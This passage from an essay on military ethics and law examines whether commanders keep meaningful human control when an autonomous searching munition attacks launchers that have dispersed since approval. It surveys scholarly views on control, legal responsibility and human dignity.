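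Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can include several strikes on several objects. They don't say how close together the objects must be, but they see dispersal as a problem because a commander knows less about each target's surroundings when the targets are far apart. They want the requirement of control to stop militaries from stretching the word "attack" to cover ever larger operations. Eight launchers parked side by side could be the object of one attack, but that is much harder to argue if they are spread over 700 km², even if they all belong to one battery.

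Wood objects that requiring direct control over individual attacks amounts to an undeclared ban. This requirement would rule out anti-missile guns that fire without a person's consent to each shot, and perhaps any weapon that releases several warheads.

This objection works better against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In 2014 that group of experts demanded full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since planning, and a means of aborting quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fired at places they couldn't fully see since the invention of the catapult, and that no one has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. Roff and Moyes require only a capacity for timely intervention, which another system or process may provide, so an onboard clock that ends the search at 06:50 might count.

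### What the crew knows at launch

Roff and Moyes also require a person to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is "still relevant". By 06:32 the location in the target package is out of date, so the crew can't claim to control what follows until it has found out where the vehicles have gone and who is near them.

Horowitz and Scharre reach a similar result with three requirements:

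- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have had proper training.

At 06:32, a crew with new pictures showing the empty moor could meet all three conditions, but a crew with only the 06:00 package could not, even if it pressed the button deliberately. Horowitz and Scharre let people rely on each other's decisions, as a pilot does when bombing a building that others have chosen. They don't accept blind trust, though, and a crew that relies on the old location after hearing about the dispersal is trusting blindly.

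They are less concerned about changes after launch. In their view, operators control a missile they cannot recall, provided they understand how it will behave. That is easy to accept when a missile flies for a minute towards an aircraft chosen by the pilot who fired it, but harder when a munition searches for ten minutes, because the crew has to know how it will behave towards everything it might meet.

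The second requirement concerns only whether the strike is lawful. A crew could meet it by establishing that every launcher in the area is a lawful target, even if it expects the munition to hit newly arrived launchers that the commander never approved. The third requirement offers some protection, since Horowitz and Scharre want weapons to behave as their operators intend. But if the crew is willing to hit any launcher, a munition that hits a new arrival still behaves as the crew intends, though not as the commander intended.

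### Control through the whole targeting process

One answer to these critics is Ekelhof's argument that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, from the political guidance at the start to the assessment after the strike. On her account, looking only at the moment a weapon fires misses most of the decisions that led to it. The absence of a person at 06:40 therefore doesn't prove that people have lost control.

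However, Ekelhof's description of that process gives little support for relying on an old approval. She stresses that intelligence staff must keep updating their material because targets and their surroundings change continually. In one of her examples, insurgents use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later they have left and local people have started to move back in. An approval based on the first week's intelligence would by then authorise bombing a building with civilians inside. She also notes that the units carrying out an attack repeat the earlier planning steps in more detail.

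So the process gives control at 06:40 only if it was still running after 06:10. If staff noticed the dispersal, updated the picture and passed it to the crew, there is a good case that people controlled the launch. If everyone treated the signed package as final, the process stopped supplying control when the vehicles drove off. (Ekelhof also sets aside the distinct problems that autonomous technology raises in dynamic targeting, which is what the search for the scattered launchers has become.)

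### Whether the weapon responds to human reasons

According to Wood, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Those reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. "Tracing" requires that at least one person behind the system's behaviour has a proper moral understanding of it.

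The commander approved the attack for four reasons: the vehicles were launchers, they belonged to the enemy, they threatened something worth protecting, and no civilians were close enough to make the harm excessive. A munition that recognises launchers checks the first. If it also breaks off when it detects people nearby, it partly checks the last. It doesn't check whether a launcher has already fired its missiles unless someone included that in the target profile.

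Dispersal weakens the tracking condition because more of the commander's reasons can stop applying without the munition reacting. The tracing condition can still be met, but the strike may trace back to someone other than the commander. The commander understood an attack on eight vehicles in a 4 km² box, not a search of the countryside. If the officer who orders the launch at 06:32 knows how far the vehicles may have gone and what the munition might mistake for a launcher, the strike traces back to that officer.

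Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition. Wood thinks this condition is too demanding and gives an office thermostat as a counterexample. Suppose he can set it only in the morning, and a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous visits in the afternoon. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason for a warmer room, but Wood thinks he still controls it and has used that control badly if the colleague falls ill.

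The thermostat example fits the launchers well, because in both cases somebody chose a setting before the facts changed. It also shows how little Wood means by control, since the thermostat's owner controls the device but can't do anything for the colleague in the afternoon. People who demand meaningful human control over a strike usually want someone to be able to protect whoever is near the target, and a setting chosen in the morning doesn't give anyone that ability.

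### Limits set before launch

Wood argues that people can control a weapon by deciding beforehand what it can do. They can choose its range and warhead, the place and time of the search, the sensors it uses and the confidence level required before it strikes. Each choice removes possible outcomes. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, control requires people in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop.

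Wood's main example is a combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends an autonomous weapon to do it. The weapon can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers very well, so the combatant sends it at night, when few bulldozers should be about. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says the combatant still controlled the weapon and knowingly accepted the risk. He calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has decided. But he adds that the person must understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. He also excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

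This is a good argument for approving a category of targets. The combatant wants to attack every armoured vehicle in the square, and the weapon does so. If the commander at 06:00 had approved attacks on every launcher in a defined area until 06:50, the munition would carry out that decision when it struck a launcher that had entered the area during that time.

The argument doesn't apply to an approval of eight particular vehicles, because the munition can't tell them from any others that have since come within its reach. By Wood's standard, the munition would no longer extend the commander's will. It might extend the will of a crew that wanted to hit any launcher, but the crew had no authority to replace the commander's decision with its own.

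The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues, roughly, that a commander controls an outcome if some available order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome wouldn't occur without that order. In the invented figures used earlier, approved launchers made up 99 per cent of the munition's matches in the box, but only 19 per cent of its matches in the full circle after half an hour. The commander's order still reliably causes an explosion somewhere in the circle, but it no longer reliably destroys an approved launcher.

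### Control that varies with the weapon and the task

Wood cites Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini among the scholars who make control depend on context. They reject a single standard for all weapons and instead match the amount of human involvement to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Their scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, has five levels:

| Level | Who does what |
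|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, while a person watches and can veto |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks on instructions given before launch |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the rule, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. Level 3 might be acceptable for a planned attack, because people have already chosen the target and only have to confirm that nothing has changed that affects the attack's lawfulness. Level 4 might be acceptable for defences against incoming missiles. Level 5 would normally be unacceptable.

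Human control over an attack on the eight launchers can drop from the top of this scale to the bottom without any change to the munition. Amoroso and Tamburrini count a salvo fired at one specific line of enemy tanks as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person has chosen all of them. An attack on eight launchers standing in a box is much the same. But they see a missing link when an operator sends a missile to find whatever targets are in a designated area, since the missile then picks the target. The munitions do the same once the launchers scatter.

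They would accept an exception if the area were small enough and the time short enough that the choice of target could still be reliably attributed to a person. A search of the original box at 06:11 might qualify, but a search of 1,257 km² would not. For the scattered launchers, their approach requires a person to look again, which takes time and needs a working link.

Britain's Brimstone missile could search for vehicles by itself, but the rules of engagement in Afghanistan didn't allow that mode. So in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

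### Who answers for a newcomer or a lorry?

If a munition destroys a vehicle that arrived after the approval, and the legal checks were adequate, nobody has committed a war crime, because the vehicle was a lawful target. But someone has exceeded an order, which is a matter for military discipline. The crew is responsible if the order covered only the eight approved launchers and the crew knew that the munition couldn't limit its attacks to those eight. The commander is responsible if the order was so vague that the crew could reasonably read it as covering any launcher. If the munition failed to apply a limit that it should have applied, investigators would have to examine its maker and the officials who accepted it into service.

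A strike that kills the driver of a civilian lorry is more serious, but it isn't necessarily a crime either. Under international criminal law, that depends on what a person intended and knew when they acted. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have interpreted knowledge of a consequence as virtual certainty that it will follow. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. That judgment suggests Roff and Moyes go too far when they write that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness in hostilities.

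The table shows how a crew's state of mind at 06:32 could matter. It simplifies a disputed area of law.

| The crew's state of mind | International Criminal Court | Tribunal's reading of "wilfully" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hit civilian lorries | Crime | Crime |
| Virtually certain that a lorry will be hit | Probably a crime | Probably a crime |
| Aware of a serious risk and goes ahead regardless | Probably not a crime | May be a crime |
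| Ought to have seen the risk but didn't | Not a crime | Not a crime |
| Made all feasible checks and was unlucky | Not a crime | Not a crime |

The invented search figures show how close these rows can be. Suppose each of the eight munitions strikes a different match, picked at random from those in the full circle. If the software mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers, the chance that at least one munition hits a lorry is 99.9 per cent. If it mistakes only 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 63 per cent. A crew that knew the second figure would think it more likely than not, but not virtually certain, that it would hit a civilian, so it might escape conviction at the International Criminal Court for a plainly unlawful launch.

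The approving commander is even harder to convict. At 06:00 the expected harm was low and the launchers were at the locations listed in the package, so the commander had no guilty knowledge. That changes if someone reports the dispersal at 06:15 and the commander still lets the launch go ahead on the old information.

Command responsibility closes only part of the gap in responsibility. It makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. (Courts differ on the exact standard of knowledge.) But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition can't commit one. The commander's liability therefore depends on what the crew did, for instance if the crew launched recklessly and the commander should have stopped it. For this reason, Roff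 and Moyes want lawyers to treat autonomous weapons as tools. A commander who orders an unlawful attack with a tool is directly responsible, with no need to show "effective control" over the machine as if it were a soldier.

Developers are even further from the strike. An engineer who hid a known error rate could still deserve severe blame, and perhaps prosecution if they knew what the weapon would be used for. But if the engineer had warned that the munition confuses lorries with launchers on busy roads, they would have a good defence against blame from a crew that sent it to search such roads.

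The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and under Additional Protocol I it must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. It can't avoid responsibility by showing that no individual had criminal intent. But compensation still requires a violation, so relatives of a driver killed after careful checks may have no claim. Some lawyers would make states pay for such deaths without proof of fault. Critics answer that money can't replace a criminal trial, which condemns a person for a wrong.

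### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*, that nobody could justly be blamed for deaths caused by some autonomous weapons. Blaming the programmers for choices they couldn't predict, or the commander for choices the order didn't determine, would be unfair. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

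Horowitz and Scharre give a real case in which this worry arises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their crews. The operators had not intended to destroy those aircraft.

Wood replies that machines don't choose anything but run processes that people started, and that people who accept a risk remain responsible for what follows. The philosopher Susanne Burri adds that a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where they can tell that its attacks will be permissible, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is to blame for the result. Roff has suggested comparing autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies train to detect mines and divers. An officer doesn't decide everything such an animal does but can be guilty of neglecting to train and look after it.

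These replies answer Sparrow's argument when the weapon is as simple as the munition in the example. The munition attacks whatever fits its target profile, and a competent crew can foresee that this may include newcomers and some lorries, so unpredictable behaviour is not the main difficulty here.

The way knowledge was divided could still leave everyone with an excuse. The commander knew why the eight vehicles mattered but not that they had scattered. The crew knew they had scattered but assumed the approval had settled what to attack. The manufacturer knew the munition's error rate but not where the crew would send it. Ekelhof describes responsibility as spread along the whole targeting process, which gives more people a chance to catch an error but also leaves more people to blame afterwards. Knowledge was similarly divided at Kunduz, where a human crew operated every weapon, so autonomy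 isn't the only cause.

The practical remedy is to make one person responsible for putting these pieces of knowledge together. Horowitz and Scharre want a clearly identifiable person to make the decision to use lethal force. In the example, a named officer could have to confirm at 06:32 that the approval still fits the situation and that the munition can stay within the approval's limits. If the munition then hits a lorry, investigators can ask what this officer knew and whether going ahead was reasonable. They may find no crime, but they will know who made the decision.

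### Does killing require a decision about this target now?

Some critics would object even if an officer took full responsibility, because they think that killing people requires someone to decide about those people at the time.

One version of the argument concerns discretion. The law permits a commander to attack an enemy launcher but almost never requires it. On Lieblich and Benvenisti's view, described earlier, somebody must therefore be able to hold fire for reasons not found in any rule. A commander who approved the attack at 06:00 exercised this discretion based on the facts at that time. If the facts have since changed, nobody has considered whether mercy or prudence is now a reason to hold fire.

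The other version concerns dignity. Building on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Sparrow later argued that even enemies in war must treat one another as persons, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with this. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, he says, in a sense nobody decides whether its target should live or die.

The commander at least considered the soldiers in the eight approved launchers and decided that attacking them was justified. Nobody has considered the soldiers in a launcher that arrived later, though they are equally lawful targets. If Sparrow is right, killing them under an approval meant for others is a wrong in addition to the breach of orders.

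Burri doesn't think an attack by a machine is disrespectful. She compares the weapon to a lion, which doesn't insult the animal it hunts. The comparison shows that the munition itself isn't disrespectful, but the complaint is about the people who sent it, because they could have arranged for someone to decide and chose not to.

A better objection is that if dignity requires a decision about each person, most long-range weapons violate it, which few defenders of the dignity argument accept. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and the soldier who dies may have arrived a minute earlier. Defenders could reply that the gunner at least decides to kill whoever is in the trench now, but a commander who approves a category of target also decides to kill whoever is operating a launcher in the area. The dignity argument therefore explains what is wrong with accidentally striking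 a newcomer better than it shows that every earlier approval is inadequate.

### The comparison with artillery

Wood notes that with anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range guns, people make the decisions earlier and somewhere else. He accepts that attackers need to take more precautions as the time and distance grow, but denies that either by itself removes control.

He is right about that, but a shell and a searching munition go wrong in different ways when the information is old. If a battery shells the box at 06:40, after the launchers have left, the attack fails and endangers anyone who has since entered the box. The shells still fall in the box, so the danger is mostly to people at a place that staff have studied. A searching munition looks for another target, so it can also move the attack to a vehicle and a place that nobody has considered.

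An anti-tank mine is closer to a searching munition, because it also attacks whatever meets its trigger conditions. But states have special rules on recording, marking and removing mines because a mine remains active after the reason for laying it has passed. The comparison therefore supports strict limits on searching munitions at least as much as it supports their use.

### Orders to subordinates, and human command

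Commanders also delegate to people. A lieutenant ordered at 06:00 to destroy eight launchers may attack at 06:40 without asking again, and nobody would say the commander had lost control. If this is acceptable, it seems odd to object when a munition attacks without a second approval.

However, the lieutenant can notice that the reason for the order has gone. Suppose the order was meant to stop the launchers from firing at a city at 07:00. At 06:40 the lieutenant finds one of them on its side in a ditch, with its crew trying to free an injured driver. The order still covers this launcher, but it won't be firing by 07:00. A sensible officer would at least ask for instructions, whereas the munition would attack the launcher if its outline still fitted the profile.

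Programmers can handle some of these cases by writing rules for circumstances they foresee, such as a launcher that has overturned and is now harmless. But a changed situation is likely to include circumstances that nobody foresaw. A court can also try the lieutenant but not a munition, so only delegation to a subordinate adds someone who answers for the strike.

People are not always good at reconsidering their orders. The Kunduz crew had second thoughts about their target and still fired on a hospital. Soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a combatant from a civilian, which leaves little time to reconsider the purpose of their orders. A munition that reliably breaks off its attack near buildings may well kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. A human subordinate can respond to a kind of change that the munition can't, but may not always do so.

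Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, nevertheless propose to build on the relationship between commanders and subordinates. They prefer the term "meaningful human command" because they think "control" suggests constant supervision, which slows an attack and fails when the enemy jams the communications link. Their model is mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. The commander states an intent, which covers the purpose of the operation, the method and the desired end state. Subordinates, who under the proposal may include machines, then use "disciplined initiative" within that intent.

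For the scattered launchers, this changes what an approval refers to. If the intent is to stop missile launches from the district, a lieutenant who came across a ninth launcher might be right to attack it. But the same intent would be a reason for the lieutenant to leave the overturned launcher alone. Given the same latitude, a munition that recognises only launchers could attack the ninth but could not judge that the wreck should be spared.

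Hepworth and colleagues themselves question how far the model suits machines. In their comparison, machines can meet the mission command principles of competence and risk acceptance but not mutual trust. For shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative, their answer is "Yes and No". They also warn that a machine is more likely to misinterpret its task or go beyond what its commander would accept in a complex environment. This warning applies to a populated district full of dispersed vehicles.

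They also describe an older version of the idea, by Devitt (2023), that would suit the example better. It uses advance control directives, modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they later can't speak for themselves. The order described earlier, which covers only tracked vehicles and expires at 06:50, would be one such directive. The munition could follow it without understanding the commander's purpose. The commander would have decided in advance how dispersal should affect the attack, so the crew would not have to guess whether an approval given for eight parked vehicles was meant to apply after they dispersed.
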